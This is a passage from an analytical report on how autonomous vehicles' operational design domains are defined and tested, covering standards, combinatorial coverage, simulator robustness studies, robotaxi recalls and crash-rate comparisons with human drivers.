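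Broad terms can also include too much. Under both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, a developer who selects a general attribute accepts everything beneath it. In PAS 1883, for example, selecting airborne particles without further detail includes smoke and volcanic ash. According to ISO 34503, no practical operational design domain will cover every occurrence, and developers should define the domain's boundary objectively and give the car a way to respond when it crosses that boundary.

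### Too many cells to test

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, and an eleventh raises the total to 4,194,304. Real taxonomies are often finer. PAS 1883 suggests 13 bands for wind, five for rain, three classes of snowfall and five kinds of airborne particle. Adding "none" for rain, snowfall and particles gives 13 × 6 × 4 × 6 = 1,872 combinations, if only one kind of particle is present at a time. Dividing each into day, night and low light gives 5,616, not counting any attributes of the road.

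Even a very large fleet can't collect enough data for each of a million cells. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) mentions data from 170 million driverless Waymo miles. Spread evenly over 1,048,576 cells, that would be about 162 miles per cell, far too few to estimate a crash rate. Most miles fall in a few common cells, so the rare ones have even fewer. Some combinations of conditions can't occur, but even if nine in ten were impossible, more than 100,000 cells would remain.

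Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of tests by giving up on complete combinations. The tester requires only that every pair of values, or every triple, appears together in at least one test. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 to cover. One test covers 45 of them at once. Orthogonal arrays, which are balanced tables of test settings, provide lists that cover them all:

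| Goal | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests conceivable | Tests in an orthogonal array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 45 × 16 = 720 | 16 | 64 |
| Every triple of values | 120 × 64 = 7,680 | 64 | 256 |
| Every complete combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

This is a good way to find faults that one or two conditions cause. If a car always fails on a wet road in low sun, the 64 tests will reveal it, because four of them include that pair. But those four tests cover at most four of the 4^8 = 65,536 possible settings of the other eight attributes. If the car fails only when the lane markings are also worn, the tests may include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. Testing every combination of three conditions would catch that fault but could miss one that needs four.

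Coverage also doesn't measure risk. A car that fails once in a thousand encounters with low sun on a wet road will probably pass all four tests. A cell also describes only the surroundings. According to ISO 34503, a test scenario also needs the behaviour of other road users, so a single cell can contain both a cyclist who rides straight on and one who swerves. Pair coverage is a sensible minimum for a test programme, but a developer can't convert it into a crash rate.

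### Where one category ends and another begins

Rain intensity varies continuously, so any boundary between light and heavy rain is partly arbitrary. PAS 1883 suggests calling rain moderate from 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour and heavy from 7.6 to 50, which groups rain at 7.7 mm per hour with rain at 49 rather than with rain at 7.5. The specification allows users to choose other bands. In an example from ASAM's concept document, rain is heavy if it exceeds 5 mm per hour and its drops are larger than 1 mm. A shower of 6 mm per hour with drops that large would be heavy under that rule but moderate under PAS 1883. Two companies could therefore report different crash rates for heavy rain from identical driving.

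PAS 1883 requires users to state the period and area over which they average rainfall, because the rain at the car's position may be much heavier than the average. It also warns that visibility describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light. Two patches of fog with the same visibility may therefore affect a car's other sensors differently.

Merging or splitting categories can even change which condition looks worst. Suppose a fleet has the following record outside clear daylight:

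| Condition | Exposure (million miles) | Crashes | Crash rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Fog | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Light or moderate rain | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Heavy rain | 0.5 | 3 | 6.0 |

With these four categories, heavy rain has the highest crash rate. If the operator merges all rain into one category, the rate for rain is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.0 and fog has the highest rate. If the operator merges rain and fog into "bad weather", the rate for that category is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 and clear nights have the highest rate. The 36 crashes are the same each time. An operator that wanted to avoid restrictions in heavy rain could hide the high crash rate there by choosing a broader category.

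Splitting the data also leaves fewer crashes in each category, which makes the rates less certain. With only three crashes in heavy rain, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.2 to 17.5 per million miles, so heavy rain may not be the worst condition. Finer categories also produce more false alarms. Among 100 equally safe categories with one expected crash each, about eight will have three or more by chance. Operators should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, or use one part of the data to choose the boundaries and another to calculate the rates.

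Conditions also interact. Suppose a car has 1.0 crash per million miles on dry roads without low sun, 1.5 on dry roads in low sun, and 1.4 on wet roads without low sun. If the two effects multiplied, the rate on wet roads in low sun would be 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. But glare off the water may hide a braking car when the stopping distance is longer, so the true rate could be 5. If only 2 percent of driving on wet roads happens in low sun, the overall rate for wet roads is 0.98 × 1.4 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.47, which is so close to 1.4 that the average hides the danger of the combination.

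Interactions between conditions also affect the ODD itself. PAS 1883 gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with separate rows for speed and rain can't express this, as the PAS 1883 annex points out, but a specification with conditional statements can. The taxonomy also warns developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain and strong wind, but it doesn't identify which of the thousands of other combinations deserve the same attention.

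### Conditions derived from data

An alternative to drawing the boundaries by hand is to derive them from recorded operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point that counts as inside the ODD, they place a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They call its value the affinity. The affinities αᵢ of all the points combine as follows:

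α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

A new condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity α reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using records reserved for that purpose and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding acceptable conditions.

Suppose two records have rain at 2 and 6 mm per hour, and each bell has a width (standard deviation) of 1 mm per hour. At 3 mm per hour, the affinities are 0.607 and 0.011, and the combined value is 1 − 0.393 × 0.989 = 0.61. At 4 mm per hour, both affinities are 0.135 and the combined value is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes 3 mm per hour but excludes 4, even though 4 lies between the two observed values. A simple range from 2 to 6 would have hidden this gap in the data. If a record shows that 3 mm per hour is outside the ODD, the method narrows the bell that contributes most until the combined value there is low enough.

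The bells have a greater advantage when there are several attributes. If a fleet has driven fast on dry roads and slowly in heavy rain, separate ranges for speed and rain would also permit fast driving in heavy rain. The bells cover only combinations close to those in the records.

However, somebody must decide beforehand which records belong in the ODD, and conditions that nobody recorded, such as smoke, can't appear as a dimension. The method also merges near-identical records and ignores how many there were, so a condition recorded once can count as much as one recorded a thousand times. The resulting boundary shows where the system has relevant experience, but doesn't measure how safe it is there. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so it still needs to be tested on road traffic. Weng and colleagues used evidence of crashes to derive safe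 regions from driving records, but those regions don't separate wet roads from dry ones.

### What caught deployed fleets out

Road incidents are a practical test of the taxonomies. If a fleet fails in a condition that was already on the list, adding categories alone would not have helped. It also matters whether cars fail one at a time or together, because a failure that stops many cars at once can block a city even if each car stops safely.

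#### Flooded roads

Flooding was listed as an operating condition well before Waymo's recall in the spring of 2026. PAS 1883 includes both "flooded roadways" and "standing water", and the CCAM Taxonomy's *Drivable area surface* (2025), an EU-funded reference, repeats them. PAS 1883 distinguishes the two by cause. A road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can remove it, while standing water tends to collect in a depression. Neither category specifies the water's depth, which a car needs to determine before driving in.

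That omission may be relevant to Waymo's failure. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), earlier versions of the software made some cars stop in traffic for small puddles. SFist infers that the new flaw was probably an overcorrection. The trade-off is real, and a single category for water on the road can't show whether a car stops for deep water without also stopping for puddles. The defect also involved a combination of attributes, since the recall concerned flooded lanes on higher-speed roads.

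Waymo cars with the same flaw encountered floodwater at different times. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) describes two incidents in San Antonio. Crews pulled one empty car from high water on 4 April, and floodwater from Salado Creek swept another away on 20 April. Surveillance cameras in Austin also recorded Waymo cars stalling on a flooded street. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated all of the recalled vehicles had the defect. One person's misjudgement of a flood reveals little about the next driver, but when cars share software, one failure is evidence about the whole fleet. A single update can also protect every car.

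#### Smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all of its autonomous vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into an emergency fire scene obscured by smoke on 20 June (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*). PAS 1883 also lists this condition. It includes "smoke and pollution" among airborne particles, and special vehicles such as ambulances and police cars under traffic. Only one car was involved in the incident, so the recall reflected a weakness the cars shared rather than several cars failing at once.

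The combination of smoke and its surroundings is more informative than the category "smoke" alone. Smoke from a distant wildfire mainly reduces visibility, but smoke in a city street may hide firefighters, hoses and a closed road. A tester who checked only whether the car could detect other vehicles through haze would have tested it in smoke, but not whether it recognised a place it should not enter. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, notes that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its cars respond to emergencies.

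Waymo's latest recalls show the same difference between naming a condition and handling it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. PAS 1883 lists road works and police vehicles but not an officer's gestures, which are behaviour that a test scenario has to supply.

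#### The San Francisco power outage

The power outage that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a gap in PAS 1883. The standard includes traffic lights as scenery and streetlights as a source of light, but it has no attribute for a power cut or for signals that have gone dark. A developer could add a category for dark signals, since both standards allow extensions, but it would have captured only part of the problem.

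Many cars failed together because they depended on the same people. SFist reports that Waymo blamed an overwhelmed crew of human monitors. At junctions without working signals, the cars sent requests to the control centre to confirm how to proceed, and too many requests arrived at once.

Suppose, for example, that ten people each handle two requests a minute, so the centre can answer 20. If five requests arrive each minute, no queue builds up. If an outage raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 40 minutes to reach the front. Each car might pass a test at a single dark junction, because the centre would reply promptly. The failure appears only when many cars meet the condition at the same time, and no description of one car's surroundings includes the number of other cars waiting for help.

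#### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

The mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan was also a failure of many vehicles together. Whether the taxonomies cover it depends on the cause. Both PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 include connectivity as an attribute, so they would cover a lost mobile connection. A fault in the operator's software or central servers would fall outside all three branches, which are scenery, environment and traffic. An annex to ISO 34503 extends the ODD to conditions inside the vehicle, but central servers are outside it.

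Simultaneous failures also weaken the statistics for a cell, because the confidence intervals above treat each crash as independent. If an outage stops 50 cars in one evening, the operator records 50 stoppages but has experienced only one outage, which is weak evidence about the next. For conditions that affect a whole fleet, an operator should therefore count separate events as well as miles, and test how many cars its remote staff and servers can support at once.

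## What do tests under changed conditions show?

In a simulator, a tester can change one condition at a time, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. Researchers have used simulated drives to score driving software separately on different categories of conditions.

### S-RAF, a robustness score over categories

Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early attempt at such a score in *S-RAF*. They created it because many companies develop their own metrics, which makes it hard for regulators to compare systems. They call a driving program robust if it sustains its performance under disturbances without collisions or traffic violations.

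These tests run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and cover nine categories of changed conditions. One category includes all kinds of weather, and another is unfamiliar traffic, such as a chaotic street scene. The other seven are sensor problems: dirt or snow covering the camera or the lidar (which measures distances with laser beams), faults in either of them, and random errors in the satellite positioning, the motion sensor and the speedometer.

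Each drive receives a driving score:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × penalty factor

The penalty factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, such as a collision or a red light. The robustness score then takes five steps:

1. Drive the route without any disturbance and record the driving score.
2. Repeat the route under each disturbance in a category, for example in three kinds of weather.
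3. Keep the lowest score in each category.
4. Divide it by the undisturbed score, which gives a retention ratio for the category.
5. Average the lowest scores over all categories.

The last step uses the scores themselves, and Omeiza and colleagues report the ratios separately. Here is one route with invented numbers, for a car that scores 80 without disturbances:

| Category | Scores under each disturbance | Lowest score | Ratio |
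|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain 72, fog 40, low sun 60 | 40 | 40 ÷ 80 = 0.50 |
| Covered camera | light dirt 70, heavy dirt 56 | 56 | 56 ÷ 80 = 0.70 |
| Positioning error | small 78, large 72 | 72 | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90 |

The robustness score is (40 + 56 + 72) ÷ 3 = 56. This equals the undisturbed score multiplied by the average ratio, 80 × 0.70. For the same average ratio, a car that drives better undisturbed scores higher, which avoids the main fault of using the retention ratio alone.

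But a cautious car and one that crashes can get the same driving score. A car that parks in the fog after 40 percent of the route, without any infraction, scores 40 × 1 = 40. A car that finishes the route but has enough collisions to cut its penalty factor to 0.4 also scores 100 × 0.4 = 40.

Omeiza and colleagues tested three programs, the best well-documented entries from CARLA's driving competitions of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The last two rows of this table are calculations from their published results:

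| | LBC (2020) | NEAT (2021) | InterFuser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed driving score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
| Robustness score | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Ratio, covered camera | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.932 |
| Ratio, camera noise | 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.239 |
| Ratio, weather | 0.216 | 0.723 | 0.239 |
| Average of all ratios | 0.660 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| Lowest score in any weather | 2.7 | 14.1 | 13.0 |

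InterFuser has by far the highest robustness score. LBC would have ranked first by average ratio, but it completed only 28 percent of its routes on average, and Omeiza and colleagues warn that its good ratios don't mean it is safe.

The weather results are the most relevant to operating conditions. NEAT's robustness score is about a third of InterFuser's, but NEAT did slightly better when each program was in its worst weather. NEAT's lowest weather score is 19.48 × 0.723 = 14.1, and InterFuser's is 54.36 × 0.239 = 13.0. This lead is small enough to be due to chance, since the published table gives one figure per category and no range, but InterFuser's large overall advantage clearly disappeared there.

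The list of categories also depends on the car. InterFuser has lidar and the other two don't, so its average covers nine ratios and theirs cover seven. Without the two lidar categories, InterFuser's ratios would average (5.716 − 0.290 − 0.804) ÷ 7 = 0.660, the same as LBC's. Having lidar lowered InterFuser's average because the test could then break the lidar too.

### Object detectors in bad weather

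Most experiments test only one part of the car, the object detector, which finds and labels vehicles, people and signs in camera images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, added artificial weather to recorded street images and tested two detectors on them. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. One detector scored 29.8 on the clean images, 27.3 in strong sunlight, 18.0 in fog, 17.0 in rain and 2.1 in snow. It kept 92 percent of its clean-image score in sunlight and 7 percent in snow. The other detector also did worst in snow, falling from 31.7 to 3.5.

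These results combine weather of different strengths, because the software chose one of five levels at random. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) looked for the point at which a detector breaks down. They took 100 photographs, most of them from dashcams, and added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5 percent. For each photograph, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector's output changed. The average over all seven conditions was 71.9 percent for Faster R-CNN, 43.5 and 43.0 percent for two versions of YOLO, and 39.6 percent for Detectron2.

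Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog level of 70 percent, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on it in thicker fog is dangerous. Thinner fog isn't necessarily safe either. If a detector first fails on five photographs at 30, 60, 80, 90 and 90 percent, the average is 70, but it has already failed on two of them by 60 percent. In the real data, Detectron2's failure points in fog varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points. Pettersen and Zhu suggest using both the average and the spread to set limits.

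The experiment also counted only the object that the detector recognised best in each photograph, so a detector that still detected the lorry ahead but missed the child beside it would have passed.

In a second experiment, the average result improved while the result in one condition got worse. A university racing team had retrained its track-cone detector on artificial bad weather. The best retrained version raised the average failure point from 83.9 to 89.6 percent, and the failure point in sun flare from 65 to 92.5 percent. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original, which had reached 72.4 percent.

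### Five detectors and a stop sign

Failing to detect an object at a given moment matters only if the car needed to have detected it by then. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study, therefore tests whether a simulated car detects a stop sign in time to stop. The car approaches the sign at a constant 30 mph (48.3 km/h), and five detectors each give a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the sign is there. The detectors pass if their average score reaches 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and stays at or above that level.

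With speed in km/h, the distance in metres is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6 + speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

For a reaction time of one second and a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, this gives 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 m. The tests use 25.55 m.

The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and the height and direction of the sun, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign. That makes 3^5 × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstructions. Many scenarios passed. Fog and a low sun, including night, were the most damaging kinds of weather. Vassilev and colleagues describe several failures in detail:

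| Weather and light | What obscured the sign | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence was lastingly above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Parked ambulance | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy night | Parked ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Rainy day | Parked ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, low sun | Tree | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 | about 8 m |

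In the three ambulance cases, the ambulance caused most of the delay, and rain and darkness added only a metre or two. A tester who varied the weather but left the view clear would have missed the more serious problem, which is a reason to test combinations of categories.

The pass mark is too lenient in the rain because the 25.55 m stopping distance assumes a dry road in every scenario. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, which Vassilev and colleagues use in an example of wet asphalt, the stopping distance is 13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 m. A car that recognised the sign at 30 m on such a road would pass the test but would not be able to stop before the sign.

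Vassilev and colleagues also use disagreement among the detectors as a warning. When only some detect the sign, their confidence values spread widely, which signals a need for caution. The warning fails when all five make the same mistake. On a real road at 25 mph, with a person standing in front of the sign, the detectors agreed almost perfectly that there was no sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m.

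Studies can reach opposite results for conditions with the same name. In Pettersen and Zhu's photographs, darkness was one of the mildest conditions, and all four detectors withstood on average at least 88 percent of the maximum darkening. In the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues, night was one of the worst. Pettersen and Zhu darkened existing pictures and tested detection of the easiest object in each, whereas Vassilev and colleagues simulated a night scene and tested detection of one particular sign, often far away. A table that listed both results under "darkness" would therefore be comparing two different tests.

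### One driving model, divided by scenario and severity

A detector only identifies what is in the scene, so it's useful to test a model that also decides where to go. In *When and How Severely*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, which takes in camera images, plans a path and writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead." They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips of real driving, once under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise, two of fog, one of darkening and one of brightening. This gave 15,968 tests.

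The first test measured how much image noise the model tolerates. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded path, and the limit is the strongest noise at which this error stays within 15 percent of its value on clean images. The limit was 50 for all clips together, and also for lane keeping and following another vehicle. It was 70, the strongest noise tested, for passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections. For nudging around an obstacle to the right, it was only 30, but this figure is based on just seven clips.

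Priyadershi and Frtunikj then measured how badly the driving model fails. In the 5,443 tests where the disturbance changed the written explanation, the planned path moved about five times as far as in the other tests. They used a statistical model to sort these path changes into six bands of severity, and they call the top two high-severity. The strongest noise and brightening changed the path by similar amounts on average, but 7.5 percent of failures under the strongest noise were high-severity, compared with 4.9 percent under brightening.

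They propose giving each scenario a "safety envelope" of two numbers, the noise limit and the share of failures that are severe. The last column below is calculated from their counts. For stop signals, for example, 302 clips × 8 disturbances = 2,416 tests, of which 602 changed the explanation, so the value is 602 ÷ 2,416 × 11.8% = 2.9%.

| Scenario | Error on clean images | Noise limit | Tests with a changed explanation | Share of those that were severe | Severe share of all tests |
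|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1.31 m | 50 | 450 of 1,704 (26%) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 1.75 m | 50 | 1,501 of 3,800 (40%) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 1.54 m | 70 | 512 of 1,416 (36%) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Right turn | 3.11 m | 70 | 88 of 320 (28%) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 2.47 m | 70 | 602 of 2,416 (25%) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 2.12 m | 70 | 981 of 2,752 (36%) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

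Stop signals and intersections tolerate the most noise but have the most severe failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy image, so the model rarely gets them wrong, but when it does, it confuses stopping with going. Lane keeping depends on finer detail and degrades earlier, in small steps. The data support their claim that these failures are severe better than their claim that they are rare. Across all eight disturbances, the model changed its explanation more often at intersections (36 percent of tests) than in lane keeping (26 percent), so failures weren't rarer at intersections.

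The noise limits are less reliable than the severity figures. Because the allowed increase in error is 15 percent of the error on clean images, it is larger in scenarios where the model already drives less accurately. The error may rise by 1.31 × 0.15 = 0.20 m for lane keeping and by 2.47 × 0.15 = 0.37 m for stop signals. The overall limit also narrowly missed being 70. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj recalculated it for the clips with a known scenario, the error at the strongest noise was 2.214 m, half a centimetre above the maximum allowed, 2.209 m. When they repeatedly resampled their clips at random, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56 percent of the samples.

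"Severe" here refers to the size of a path change, because the recordings can't show what would have happened next. A model that wrongly stops at a green light and one that runs a red light may both end up far from the recorded path, but running the red light is much more likely to kill somebody. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore call their severity bands a proxy, and they leave open what share of severe failures society should accept.

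### Why a perception score is not a safety score

Many perception errors do no harm. Li, Liu and colleagues note that a car may behave the same even if its detector misses a vehicle in the left lane or mistakes it for a pedestrian. At 30 mph on a dry road, missing a stop sign at 60 m makes no difference if the car recognises it by 26 m.

A small loss of performance can also be fatal. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 980 of 1,000 images in clear air and in 970 in fog, so it retains 99 percent of its performance. That score doesn't depend on which ten extra images the detector misses. If they show different people far down the road, the misses probably do no harm. But if they are ten consecutive images of one child in front of the car, and the camera takes ten images a second, the car fails to detect the child for a second, during which it travels 13.4 m at 30 mph.

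The rest of the car can also compensate for poor perception. Behind the parked ambulance, the detectors recognised the stop sign at 13.55 m, which is much too late at 30 mph. At 30.7 km/h (19 mph), the stopping distance on a dry road is 30.7 ÷ 3.6 + 30.7² ÷ 187.5 = 8.5 + 5.0 = 13.5 m, so a car at that speed could have stopped. It would have had to slow down before seeing the sign, perhaps because it detected that the ambulance was blocking its view. The simulated car could not do this because the test fixed its speed.

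Perfect perception doesn't guarantee good driving either. Omeiza and colleagues also ran CARLA's own driving program, which receives the true position of everything around it instead of using sensors. It scored 26.7 on their route, about half the score of InterFuser, which uses cameras and lidar.

Perception tests are still useful because they show an engineer which part failed and in which condition. But a regulator who wants to know how many people will be hurt needs a test that also includes the planner, the brakes and the other traffic.

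### Tests of the whole driving system

In a closed-loop test, the software drives the simulated car, and each decision changes what it meets next. The software can slow down, and the tester can count collisions. Li, Liu and colleagues tested three programs that had learned to drive by trial and error in eight situations that often precede crashes, on four routes each. PPO, SAC and TD3, named after their learning methods, collided on 25, 63 and 75 percent of the routes, respectively.

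PPO had the best average, but it crashed on every route that involved changing lanes or passing a vehicle, and on none of the others. SAC never crashed in those two situations. These figures are rough because each situation had four routes. If the routes were a random sample, no crashes in four would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to 60 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

They also had another program steer a nearby vehicle into the tested car's path. On one map, this raised the collision rate of CARLA's Autopilot from 1 to 17 percent and PPO's from 34 to 81 percent. Ranking the two by the relative increase in collision rate would favour PPO, whose rate rose 2.4-fold compared with Autopilot's 17-fold, even though Autopilot remained far safer. Ranking them by the relative drop in collision-free routes would favour Autopilot. Its share of routes without a collision fell from 99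 to 83 percent, which is 84 percent of the original share, while PPO's fell from 66 to 19 percent, or 29 percent of the original.

These system tests varied the traffic, while the detector tests in the same study varied the weather, so the study doesn't show how many more collisions the detectors' worse performance in snow would cause. S-RAF comes closer because it tests a complete system in bad weather, but its driving score combines collisions with unfinished routes.

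Newer benchmarks cover more situations. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a new driving model, describes Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA and has 220 short routes with 44 types of scenario and 23 kinds of weather. Those routes can cover at most 22 percent of the 1,012 possible combinations of scenario and weather (44 × 23). *BLUE* also uses Fail2Drive, a 2026 benchmark with 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones, to test whether a system can also handle unfamiliar cases.

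Bench2Drive reports results by driving skill as well as overall, and a model that ranks higher overall can rank lower on a particular skill. *CLEAR* (2026), which introduces a new model, also lists scores for several older ones. ThinkTwice has a higher overall driving score than TCP-traj, 62.4 against 59.9, but succeeds in only 35.8 percent of the emergency-braking tests, against 51.7 percent for TCP-traj. For a street where children run into the road, TCP-traj would be the better choice of the two despite its lower overall score.

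Closed-loop tests can also count crashes that the tested car didn't cause. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributed 151 of 192 crashes from one automatic test generator to the other vehicles. Another analysis found that the tested car was not responsible for 25 of 104 crashes in scenarios from the CARLA Leaderboard. Omeiza and colleagues modelled their traffic on the CARLA competitions, so a low S-RAF score may partly reflect bad driving by other vehicles. Repetition also distorts crash counts. One generator produced 52 crash scenarios, but only four were distinct.

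Other tests are too easy. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a car that joins a main road at constant speed without reacting to other vehicles. Suppose another vehicle approaches at the same speed, and the two can crash only when both are within 5 m of the merging point. Their distances from that point must then differ by 10 m or less for a crash to happen. If the difference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 m, the car passes 90 percent of the tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues therefore want tests that a car can pass by driving carefully but fails if it keeps a constant speed.

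Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most can pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it. Of their findings, this one causes the most trouble for robustness testing, because testers usually assume that a system that passes the hard test will pass the easier one. The finding concerns traffic, and Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether a detector that fails in some weather will also fail in worse weather. If not, a detector that passes in heavy fog could still fail in light fog, and the tester has to check both.

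### Does simulated fog behave like real fog?

All of these results depend on how well artificial conditions match real ones, and several of the experiments reveal a mismatch. When Pettersen and Zhu added the faintest snow to their photographs, every detector's confidence dropped sharply, then recovered as the snow got heavier. They attribute this to the software that draws the snow, because real snow doesn't become easier to see through as it gets heavier. Their method still records the first failure, so a detector that stops detecting a car at 2.5 percent snow but detects it again at 30 percent scores 2.5.

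CARLA has similar problems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, its images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras stay sharp at speeds where real ones would blur. For another experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues had to retrain two detectors on CARLA images because the versions trained on photographs did worse in the simulator. The stop-sign study used detectors trained on photographs, so the graphics may have caused some of their failures. They can't explain all of them, because the same detectors recognised an unobstructed sign in time on a clear simulated day.

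*DriveE2E* (2025) makes simulated streets and traffic more realistic by reproducing 15 real intersections in the CARLA simulator, with 800 traffic scenarios recorded by roadside sensors. But the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a real driver would probably have avoided the collision. CARLA still generates the images, so reproducing real intersections doesn't make the fog more realistic.

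The only direct comparison with the road in these experiments comes from two drives by Vassilev and colleagues, both with a person standing in front of the stop sign. At 10 mph, the detectors' confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, they recognised the sign only at 13 m, too late to stop. The simulator had also shown sudden losses of confidence and late recognition, so the drives broadly support its results for obstructed signs. They don't test its results for fog or rain, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the check as qualitative.

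A stronger check would repeat the same foggy approach on a test track, measure the visibility in metres and compare the distances at which the car recognises the sign. If the car recognises it at 30 m in the simulator but at 24 m on the track, and needs 25.55 m to stop, it passes in the simulator and fails on the track. If the simulator overestimates the recognition distance by the same 6 m for every car, it can still show which car copes best with fog, but a safe visibility limit would have to come from the track. Pettersen and Zhu ask for the same kind of calibration, with fog strength converted into visibility and rain strength into millimetres per hour. Each category needs its own check, because the simulator's accuracy may differ between rain and snow.

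## What do crash records show about safety in different conditions?

Crash records from public roads cover actual collisions in rain and darkness, which a simulator can only imitate. But conditions on the road don't change one at a time, and the mileage for each condition is often missing. The existing records are therefore much better for comparing a fleet with human drivers across a whole city than for showing how its safety differs by weather or light.

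### An independent comparison in four cities

The main independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The hardest part was counting the same kind of crash on both sides. Companies report their crashes to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order, which until June 2025 covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure somebody or cause damage above a threshold, and often don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Teoh and colleagues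 narrowed the companies' reports in four steps:

1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or involved a human driving. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. The answer was "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and they kept both groups.
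4. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, the only company that published its mileage. In 64 of the 89, the car had no human driver.

The human crash data come from police records in the same urban areas and exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and human drivers had 901,525 in about 222 billion. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile.

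| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 | 0.13 to 3.74 |
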